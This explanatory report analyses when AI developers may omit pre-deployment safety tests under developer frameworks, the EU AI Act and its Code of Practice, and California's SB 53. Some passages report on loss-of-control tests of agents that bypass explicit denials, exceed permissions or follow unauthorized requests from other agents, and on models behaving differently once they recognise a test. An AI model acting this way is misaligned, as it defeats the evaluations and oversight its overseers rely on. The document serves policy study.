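# When AI developers may skip pre-deployment safety tests, and how their reasons are reviewed

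## What does it mean to justify leaving out a safety test?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Before releasing a model, they usually run pre-deployment evaluations, which test it for abilities and tendencies that could cause serious harm. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate such models, describes evaluations as methods for testing a system's properties empirically. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026) adds that the testing happens before anyone buys or deploys the system. The term covers tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and what someone can make it do by bypassing its safeguards. Some developers use narrower terms. In Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a "safety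 eval" measures only a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not its specific capabilities.

Developers need such tests because they do not build in a model's abilities one by one. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly in training. They called for risk assessments before deployment and for outside experts to examine the models, and they doubted that self-regulation would be enough. Since then, governments have written some rules, and many developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they assess, when, and what follows from the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, counted twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some of these rules and policies let a developer omit a test if it can give a reason.

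### What the tests look like

One worry about AI models is that they could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had teams of experts work on set problems with its model Claude Mythos 5.2, and graders scored their reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the system card, the public document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. One problem concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria (presumably safer to design than a human pathogen), and 13 of its 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In a second scenario, on rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Still, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged the model to be still below the second of its biology thresholds.

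The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recently tested how well AI models can carry out a cyber attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested OpenAI's models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off. Each model started with network access but no login for the company's systems, and had to recover an administrator's password hash from the research department. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The result should be discounted somewhat because, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), no human defenders were watching the network and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.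 A test of this kind counts as a pre-deployment evaluation only if it is run before release.

Loss of control means, roughly, that a model acts outside the limits its operators have set. Tests for it give the model a task, place an obstacle or a prohibition in its way, and record what it does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several tests that measure whether agents (models that act over many steps with tools) bypass an explicit denial, exceed their permissions, or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents.

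In ordinary benchmarking, developers score models on a fixed set of problems and the highest score wins. Safety testing differs partly in what counts as a good result. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge but may be less safe, since it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. Developers also have less motive to find out how well a model designs weapons than to get a good score on a coding benchmark, so a serious safety evaluation needs deliberate work to draw the ability out. OpenAI's framework, in the extracts that METR prints, calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the highest settings and the best available supporting software, and OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound. A test run with little effort can therefore look reassuring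 only because it failed to draw out an ability the model has.

### Omissions, and the reasons for them

An omission is a test that a rule or the developer's own policy calls for, but that the developer did not run or ran only in a reduced form. The justification is the developer's written reasons for the omission. For example, suppose a hypothetical developer has a large model, Model A, and a smaller related model, Model B, and its safety framework calls for an expert biology exercise before every release. If the developer runs the full exercise on Model A but gives Model B only a multiple-choice quiz, that is an omission for Model B.

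Two other terms are easy to confuse with this one. An exemption is a condition written into a rule that removes the duty to test once the developer shows the condition is met. If the framework said that no exercise is necessary for a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power used for one already tested, the developer would only have to show that Model B's training met that limit. A waiver is permission from a named official or body to leave out a particular test, which that official or body can also refuse to give.

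"Comply or explain" is looser than either. Those subject to such a rule must either follow it or state, publicly or to a regulator, why they have not. The idea comes from a British effort to set standards for company boards without legislation. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report* recounts how two listed companies, Coloroll and Polly Peck, collapsed suddenly after publishing healthy-looking accounts. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Adrian Cadbury. The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a voluntary code for boards of directors, and recommended that every listed company state whether it complied and "give reasons for any areas of non-compliance". The Committee thought this would work better than a statute,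 arguing that a legal minimum would tempt boards to follow the letter of the requirements and neglect the spirit. According to Board Agenda, the Financial Times journalist William Kay coined the name soon afterwards, and more than 50 countries have since copied the code.

The Cadbury code let companies give any reasons they liked. Rules on AI testing can limit the acceptable reasons, which might be of four kinds: the model is outside the rule, other evidence already answers the test's question, the test cannot be done, or an urgent need outweighs the need for the test.

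Under developers' frameworks, whether a model must be tested often depends on how much it has changed. Among the frameworks METR excerpts, OpenAI's covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one) only if their capability has risen unexpectedly and significantly. Google DeepMind assesses a later version again if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic's version 2.2, since replaced, required a comprehensive assessment if a model's "effective compute", a measure of computing power adjusted for better methods, had increased by a factor of four, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Below those thresholds, no further testing was necessary. Skipping a test in such a case is not strictly an omission, because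 the rule never required it. But the developer still has to establish that the model falls outside the rule, which takes at least a rough measurement of what it proposes not to measure carefully. Anthropic's policy provided for a preliminary assessment for this purpose.

A developer may instead concede that the rule applies but argue that it already knows the answer. The framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, includes this kind of reasoning. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organization's model, and evaluators have found that other model to be definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains a more formal version of this comparison. The reasoning is reasonable, but it depends on the quality of the benchmarks, and the *International AI Safety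 Report 2026* (2026) finds that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to assess. If Model B is worse than Model A at general science questions, it is probably also worse at planning a biological attack, but this is uncertain, particularly if the developer trained Model B on a great deal of biology.

Sometimes a developer cannot run a test, or cannot run it safely. The same report notes that evaluating a model for certain dangerous capabilities might require prompting it to engage in the dangerous activity, including some tasks involved in weapons development. The obstacle can also be more ordinary and temporary. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in 2026, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. By the time of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and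 security efforts*, its internal cyber evaluations were running again with new protections. A developer that skips a test because it cannot currently be run should therefore say when it will try again. The delay also doesn't mean that the model should go ahead untested in the meantime. The coding company Magic promises in its framework that if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its dangerous-capability tests are ready, it will halt further development until they are.

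Urgent need is a different kind of reason for skipping a test. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in Model A and a corrected version is ready, but the biology exercise would take another three weeks. The developer admits that the test applies, that it could run the test and that the result might matter, but claims that waiting would do more harm than releasing. This is a judgement about two risks, one of which nobody has measured. It seems a natural case for a waiver, because it is hard to list in advance every emergency that should qualify.

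A developer who says that the rule doesn't cover Model B, or that other evidence answers the question, is claiming that nothing important is missing. A developer who says that the test is impossible or the release is urgent is admitting that something is missing, so it is fair to ask how they will make up for it. They might release the model to a few customers first, or assume the worst about its abilities and add safeguards to match.

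### Who judges the reasons, and when

If a developer's only justification for leaving out a safety test of Model B is that it is smaller than Model A, what happens next depends on the kind of review.

Under prior approval, a reviewer must accept the developer's reasons before release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval regulation might work for advanced AI, describes the developer's task as showing, before deployment, that the model and the measures around it meet each requirement on a predefined list. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators might in time approve large training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A run would not go ahead unless regulators were assured that the risks were low enough. The burden of proof is on the developer, so Model B could not be released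 until its one-line justification had become a proper argument.

With later review, the developer releases the model first, and a regulator or other reviewer may check the reasons afterwards. The developer may still formally bear the burden of justification, since the rule can require it to have good reasons and produce them on request. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks require companies to give their reasons for going ahead in a report on the model. In practice, much of the burden passes to the reviewer, because Model B stays on sale until somebody finds the fault, and the reviewer usually knows less about the model than its developer does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges this difference in knowledge and announces employee-like access for a team from METR to narrow it.

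The Cadbury arrangement is an example of mere publication. The Stock Exchange could censure a company that failed to make its statement, but nobody had to find the reasons convincing. The Cadbury Committee wanted auditors to check only those parts of the statement where compliance could be objectively verified, and it relied on shareholder pressure for the rest. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves that a reason is bad and then find a way to act on it. Shareholders at least knew whether the same person was chairman and chief executive, and only had to judge the excuse. (There is now a good deal of evidence on how well they judged such excuses.) Readers of a system card are worse placed, because the test that would settle the question was not run. Even when developers do publish results, the forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues, they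 usually do not explain why those results indicate safety. Under mere publication, the developer would not have to add anything to its one line about Model B.

### Why accept reasons at all

One could avoid these difficulties by requiring every test for every model. The first objection is the time and money this would take, though both vary widely between tests. By Help Net Security's account, the median run on AISI's network took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports 12 attempts by the newer model, or about $2,000 in all, which is trivial for a large developer. But AISI spent five months building the network, and tests that depend on people can also take a lot of time. If all 32 participants in Anthropic's two scenarios worked the full 16 hours,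 the exercise took more than 500 hours of expert time for a single model. Time and money seem a fair reason not to repeat a human study on a minor variant, but a poor reason to skip an automated test that already exists.

Tests also repeat one another across sibling models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as thezvi explains, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Measuring the model's raw ability twice with the safeguards off would add no information. But a test of Fable's safeguards would reveal little about those of Mythos, so even when two products share the same underlying model, repetition justifies skipping only some tests.

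Tests also go out of date. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its network, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first try. Once every new model passes a test, the results no longer show which models are stronger. For tests of behaviour, OpenAI reports that settings which seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently. A rule that requires particular tests will therefore eventually make developers run some that are no longer informative, unless it lets them explain why they did something else. This problem is also part of the wider dispute over whether regulators should write fixed rules or broad principles.

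However, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* observes that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. The worry is that the company that gains from skipping a test also writes the reasons for skipping it. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them. The missing test is therefore often what would have shown those reasons to be wrong.

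## When may a developer leave out a test under EU rules?

In the European Union, the duty to test a powerful AI model comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm that could come from the most capable models of this kind. Under the text given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a provider, usually the model's developer, must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks. Article 55 does not list particular tests or describe any case in which a provider may leave one out.

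That detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, officially published on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dated 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, which involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than choosing its own method. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

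The relevant chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers safety and security. It has ten commitments, each with more detailed "measures", and appendices that contain most of the exceptions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

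### A full assessment before release

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment, at a minimum, before it places a model on the EU market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every assessment covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and the harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

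Model evaluations are part of the analysis. They must be at least state of the art, rigorous and reproducible, and the testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse it. The drafters considered 20 business days or more an appropriate period for most risks and methods. At other times, a signatory runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, which need not meet the same standards. It runs them at trigger points that it has justified in its safety framework.

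Even in the full assessment, a developer can sometimes do less without claiming an exception. The Code lists testing methods only as examples, including question sets, attempts to break the safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people. A signatory must choose methods that suit the model and the risk, and must include some open-ended testing. It need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. According to a recital, signatories will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

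The developer that gave Model B only a multiple-choice quiz could argue that a quiz suits a weak model. This is a decent argument if Model B cannot answer the elementary questions even when the testers try hard to help it. If Model B does well, the quiz has ruled nothing out, and the developer needs a better test.

The developer must keep track of its key decisions and its justifications for its methods, and show them on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If its safety framework had promised the expert exercise, using the quiz instead would also be a departure from the framework. Signatories must review their frameworks at least every 12 months after a release, and the review must cover any such departures and the reasons for them. This is a form of "comply or explain", but the explanation may come months after the model is released.

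### Leaving out the outside evaluators

The Code is more definite about outside testing. Appendix 3.5 requires adequately qualified independent external evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is that the model is a "similarly safe or safer model", which roughly means that it adds no material risk compared with a model that has already gone through the process. The second is that the developer searched for evaluators but failed to appoint any who were qualified. Neither exception covers the tests the developer runs itself.

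A developer may go ahead without an outside test if it searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot appoint one. The evaluator must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it has to see. The developer must search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint anyone, it must treat the missing test as a possible source of extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify how much weight this uncertainty should carry, so a developer could acknowledge it and still reach the same conclusion.

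The word "early" matters because a call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, without any time for contracts. A developer that opens its call four weeks before the release date will find any candidates too late to use them. The exception should not cover that developer, because its problem is its own timetable and not a shortage of evaluators, but the Code sets no minimum lead time. Evaluators might also turn the job down because the terms are poor. The Code obliges developers to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, so a sceptical reviewer could ask to see what the developer offered.

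### Comparing a model with an earlier one

The other exception depends on a comparison with a safe reference model. A developer applies the conditions for a reference model, in Appendix 2.1, separately to each systemic risk, so a model may be a reference for biological weapons but not for cyber attacks.

- The reference model has completed the full risk assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its model report, the document on the model's risks that a signatory sends to the Office. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the Code came out.
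- The developer knows enough about the reference model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model it presumes the same only if the developer has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters (the numbers that result from training).
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

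The AI Office need only have "received" the report, not read it or agreed with it. A reference model may therefore count as "safe" only because its own developer judged it safe and submitted the report. However, the Code requires more knowledge of the reference model than G42's framework, which lets the company compare public benchmark scores.

Once the developer has a reference model, Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for the new model.

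- After identifying the new model's risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any risk scenario that is materially different from those of the reference model.
- On relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must still be at least state of the art, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
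- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

When judging the scores and the known differences, the developer must also leave a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the permission to disregard minor increases. Suppose the reference model scores 60 on a benchmark with a measurement error of about three points. A cautious developer would want the new model to score 57 or less, while a relaxed one might accept 61 and call the increase minor. Both could cite the text, and a reviewer would need some statistics to tell whether the two models' scores really differ.

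The exception thus replaces outside evaluators with a risk identification process and a set of lightweight benchmarks. This seems reasonable when the gap between the models is large, but when the gap is small, the result depends heavily on whether the benchmarks measure the dangerous ability.

It is less clear whether a similarly safe model also needs less testing by its own developer. No provision excuses it from the developer's own evaluations, but a clause in Appendix 2.2 about models that lose their similarly safe status mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that the drafters expected developers to do less. For Model B, the safer reading is that the developer may go without outside evaluators but must still explain why its quiz was an appropriate test.

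### Model B gets new tools

Suppose Model A has completed its full assessment, including an expert biology exercise and tests by outside evaluators, and the AI Office has received the report. The developer now wants to release Model B, which has similar training data and the same safeguards. On two biology benchmarks, Model A scores 58 and 63 percent, and Model B scores 46 and 55. The developer can find no way to misuse Model B that wouldn't also work with Model A, and knows of no respect in which Model B is more dangerous. Model B therefore counts as a similarly safe or safer model for biological risk, so the developer can release it without an outside biology test.

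Three months later, the developer wants to let Model B search the web and use protein-design software. Model A had neither tool when the developer and the outside evaluators assessed it.

| Condition | Model B at first release | Model B with the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| No materially different risk scenario | Met: a misuser would ask it the same kinds of question as Model A | Probably not met: the model could run design software on the misuser's behalf |
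| Benchmark scores no higher than Model A's | Met: 46 against 58, and 55 against 63 | Unknown until the developer reruns the benchmarks with the tools switched on |
| No known difference that could materially raise the risk | Met: a smaller model with the same safeguards | Not met: the tools are such a difference |

All three conditions must hold, so Model B loses the exception even if its scores barely change. Its earlier status does not carry over to the version with tools. The Code's glossary treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, but a comparison between models refers to a single version of each, so Model B with tools needs its own comparison. If the developer had already put a version of Model A with the same tools through the full assessment, it could compare Model B with that version and might keep the exception. A developer that plans to add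 tools to a whole family of models has a reason to test its largest model with them first.

The developer must finish testing before it releases the model with the tools. Measure 7.6 lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that may require an updated model report. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the updated report and a new full assessment before offering the changed model on the market. For biological risk, this means finding outside evaluators, or searching for them and failing. Meanwhile, the developer can keep offering the old version without tools.

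The duty applies only to material changes, so much still depends on the developer's own judgement. Most people would agree that protein-design software is material to a biology assessment. But a company might add a better search tool, then a longer working memory, then permission to run code, and judge each one immaterial. A reviewer should therefore compare the current version with the one that outside evaluators last examined, as well as with last month's.

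### When the reference model turns out to be unsafe

Even if Model B stays the same, its developer may discover that people can easily bypass Model A's safeguards. That may be a reasonable ground for believing that Model A's risks are unacceptable, in which case Model A can no longer serve as a safe reference model. Model B's developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model or do everything the comparison had allowed it to skip, including the outside tests.

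This clause does not take Model B off the market during those six months. The period makes sense if only Model A has the problem, for example an ability that the smaller Model B lacks. It makes much less sense here, because Model B has the same safeguards and probably the same weakness.

Other parts of the Code reduce this problem somewhat. The Code lists a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" as an example of a reason to update a model report, and its glossary counts safe reference models as similar. Model B's developer may therefore have to revise its report within a reasonable time, well before the six months are over. If the developer no longer finds Model B's own risks acceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

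### Models from before the Code

Any model on the market before the Code was published may serve as a reference model, even if it never went through the Code's assessment. The developer must still know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but it does not have to show that anyone tested the model for anything in particular.

Such a clause was useful because no model had completed the Code's assessment when the Code came out. Without it, a developer releasing a slightly smaller version of an existing model would have had no assessed model to compare it with, and would have had to bring in outside evaluators for a product weaker than the one already on sale. If the older model is dangerous, the public is already exposed to that danger, and a weaker version probably adds little to it.

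Time on the market is poor evidence about rare disasters. We would expect a year without a biological attack if the older model were no help to an attacker, but also if it were quite helpful and hardly anyone had tried. The clause therefore lets a developer show that a new model is no worse than an older one whose safety nobody has established.

This clause matters less every year for the most capable new models, because a model that scores materially higher than everything on sale in July 2025 cannot use any of those models as its reference. It remains useful for small, cheap models that only now match the large ones of 2025. Developers may also be keenest to release these smaller models without much testing.

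The rules do not clearly prevent a chain of comparisons either. A developer could assess Model B without outside evaluators, then use it as the reference for Model C. If each new model scores one point higher than the last and the developer calls each increase minor, the fifth new model is five points above the one that outsiders examined. The safety margin and the condition about "other reasonable grounds" should stop this at some point, but the Code does not limit the number of comparisons in a chain. A sensible reading of the rule would require developers to go back to a fully tested model for each comparison.

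### Who sees the reasons, and when

A signatory writes its reasons for an omission in the model report. If it relies on a comparison with a reference model, Measure 7.3 requires it to justify how the reference model and the new model each meet their conditions. One sentence saying that Model B is smaller than Model A would not be enough. If no independent external evaluator took part in the tests, Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to justify how one of the two exceptions applied.

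The AI Office must have access to the full report by the time the signatory places the model on the market, with redactions only where national security laws require them. But the developer doesn't need the Office's approval and can release Model B on the day it sends the report. This is later review, so the model will already be in use by the time the Office responds to a bad justification by demanding information or imposing fines.

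The full report can also arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. Meanwhile, the signatory must submit an interim report. In it, the signatory must explain why it finds the risks acceptable, describe anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, and state whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision to release. The signatory can leave out the material that Measures 7.3 and 7.4 require. The Office could therefore learn that there was no outside input but not find out why until three weeks after release.

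The AI Office may have had some warning from the developer's safety framework. A signatory must finalize the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the Office access within five business days of finalizing it. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, has a section on similarly safe or safer models. A developer that fills in such a section explains in advance how it will compare its models in general, but not why Model B qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

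People outside the AI Office see much less. The Code calls for a public summary of a model report only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also notes, developers need not publish one for a similarly safe or safer model. If all of a signatory's models have that status, it need not publish a summary of its framework either. A developer that failed to find evaluators does not get these exemptions, but its public summary only has to describe the assessment results and safeguards in general terms, so the failed search can remain known only to the company and the AI Office.

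Similarly safe status has other consequences after release. Signatories normally have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model on the market, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to the model's written reasoning where there is any. They must also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who keep to certain rules. A developer need not give this access for a risk on which its model counts as similarly safe or safer. Nor does it have to send the AI Office a new report on the model every six months, provided that the status covers all the systemic risks it has identified. (The six-monthly duty applies only to a company's most capable models, so a small sibling like Model B would usually escape it anyway.)

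These exemptions all depend on the same judgement by the developer, and together they remove most of the ways an outsider could find out that the judgement was wrong. No outside evaluator tests Model B before release or has a right to test it without its safeguards afterwards, and the developer need not tell the public that it relied on a comparison. The AI Office is the only outside reader the Code guarantees. There is a case for each exemption; for example, a large developer may release many small variants, and a public summary of each would mostly repeat the main model's. But it would be better if the developer had to publish at least the name of the reference model and the two sets of scores, which would hardly reveal any trade secrets.

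### How the exceptions changed in drafting

The third draft of the Code appeared on 11 March 2025. LexisNexis (2025) describes it as a move from prescriptive rules to a focus on results, which gives companies more room to decide how to reach the Code's safety aims. The drafters also removed the key performance indicators, which were meant to measure compliance. In the introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they told stakeholders not to expect such indicators in the final text and said that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final chapter.

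The third draft had an exception for "safely derived models". The name suggests that a model would get lighter treatment because its developer made it from a safe one, for example by fine-tuning it or by training a small model to imitate a large one. The final Code does not use the term and instead compares the new model with a reference model. This is broader in that the new model need not come from the reference model and may even come from a different company. But it also excludes some derived models. Model B with its new tools is still derived from Model A, but it fails the comparison. Comparison seems the better test, since fine-tuning can add dangerous abilities as well as remove them.

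Industry had reason to object to the rules on outside testing. Every outside test takes weeks and gives strangers access to an unreleased product. There may also be few people qualified to test for some risks, such as nuclear ones, so a duty without exceptions could delay a release through no fault of the developer. Appendix 3.5 largely addresses these objections with one exception for models that add nothing new and another for a shortage of evaluators.

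Safety advocates object to letting the developer decide whether it qualifies for either exception, because a developer that wrongly believes Model B is harmless will also wrongly believe that the model needs no outside test. The safety margin and the written justification in the final text only partly address this objection.

How often companies will use the exceptions depends partly on how many companies the rules cover. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters said they had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the drafters doubted whether this threshold would keep working as it had when the Act passed. As computing power gets cheaper, more models well behind the leaders will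 exceed the threshold. Many of them could be good candidates for the comparison, but their developers would often lack the detailed knowledge of a leading company's model that the Code requires.

### Developers that have not signed

A company that does not follow the Code must still obey Article 55. Unless it follows a harmonised European standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the article's second paragraph (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*). The same paragraph, as published on the Future of Life Institute's site, lets companies rely on codes of practice only until such a standard exists, so the Code's exceptions may be temporary.

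Suppose a non-signatory releases Model B without any outside testing. It is not entitled to the two exceptions, because they belong to a document it declined to sign. But the testing duty in Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, so the company might argue that it has left out nothing the law requires. It would still have to defend its whole method by showing that its tests reflect the state of the art and that it has dealt adequately with the systemic risks, whereas a signatory mainly has to explain where it used an exception.

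In practice, the non-signatory would probably rely on a reason the Code accepts. If it could show that Model B meets every condition for a similarly safe model, the Commission would find it awkward to reject a reason that it allows signatories to give. A company with a weaker reason, such as a fixed launch date, could not use the Code to support it. Signatories are not fully protected either, since the Code's opening objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

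### Explaining why a system is not high-risk

The AI Act has another rule under which a company writes down why it is exempt. It covers AI systems, roughly the finished products that companies build with models. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment. Systems for those uses normally count as high-risk, and their providers have duties on risk management, data quality, documentation and testing. Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat a system for a listed use as exempt if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The accepted grounds are narrow. For example, the system might only perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate job applications, or improve the result of work a person has already completed. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption.

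No official has to agree before the provider releases the system. The provider documents its assessment and registers the system in an EU database. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, would have dropped the registration requirement. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the final amendments keep the requirement but simplify the database entry.

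The simplification removed the provider's reasons from the entry. The earlier list of required information, in Statewatch's *Annex II*, required a provider to name the Article 6(3) condition it relied on and briefly summarize its reasons. The final law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), drops the summary but still requires the provider to name the condition. It does not amend Article 6(3). In a recital to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators argued that a shorter entry would be more proportionate without undermining protection. They added that providers must still document their assessment before release and that national authorities should be able to request it.

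Leaving the summary out of the database spares a provider little work, because it has to write the full assessment anyway and could copy a few sentences from it. The loss to oversight is larger, because a journalist or a rejected applicant could have used the summary to notice that a supposedly procedural tool was in fact ranking candidates, and could have told the authorities. The authorities now have to decide which assessments to request without such tips. They are also worse placed than the AI Office, which gets a signatory's reasons without having to ask.

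The rule does not apply yet, because the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the classification rules and duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Once the rules apply, the entry for the tool that finds duplicate applications will show that its provider relied on the "narrow procedural task" condition. An authority that doubts this will have to ask for the rest of the provider's assessment.

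## What must a developer explain under American law?

American law has no counterpart to the two exceptions in the EU's Code of Practice, mostly because it does not require particular tests. The federal government tests some models by voluntary agreement with their developers, but the binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois. Each state requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer does not need anyone's permission to skip a test. If someone challenges the omission, the developer's best defence is to show that its framework did not require the test.

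### Which models California covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", but most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

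The count of operations includes those used for any later fine-tuning or other material modification of an earlier model. Suppose Model A took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If the developer made Model B by trimming Model A and retraining it, Model A's training counts towards Model B's total, and the law covers both. If the developer trained Model B separately with 4 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 requires neither tests nor a report for it, although the EU would presume that it has systemic risk. The statute is unclear about the common case in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers.

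SB 53 also covers only "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyber attack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. This list omits large-scale manipulation, which every full assessment under the EU Code must cover.

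The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without using an AI model. A developer might therefore defend a limited biology test by arguing that all the information Model B can provide is already in textbooks. This argument would be weak if Model B can also help people apply that information, which an expert exercise is meant to measure.

### The framework and the report

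A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. Several concern testing. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards in response, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The other subjects include security against theft of the model, incident response, internal governance and the risks of internal use.

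The statute sets no minimum for most of this. A framework promising to bring in outside evaluators "where we consider it useful" would probably satisfy the provision on third parties, since it describes an approach. The legislature found that the major developers already had voluntary frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It wrote a law mainly about reporting and left developers to decide what to test.

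The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the reporting requirement.

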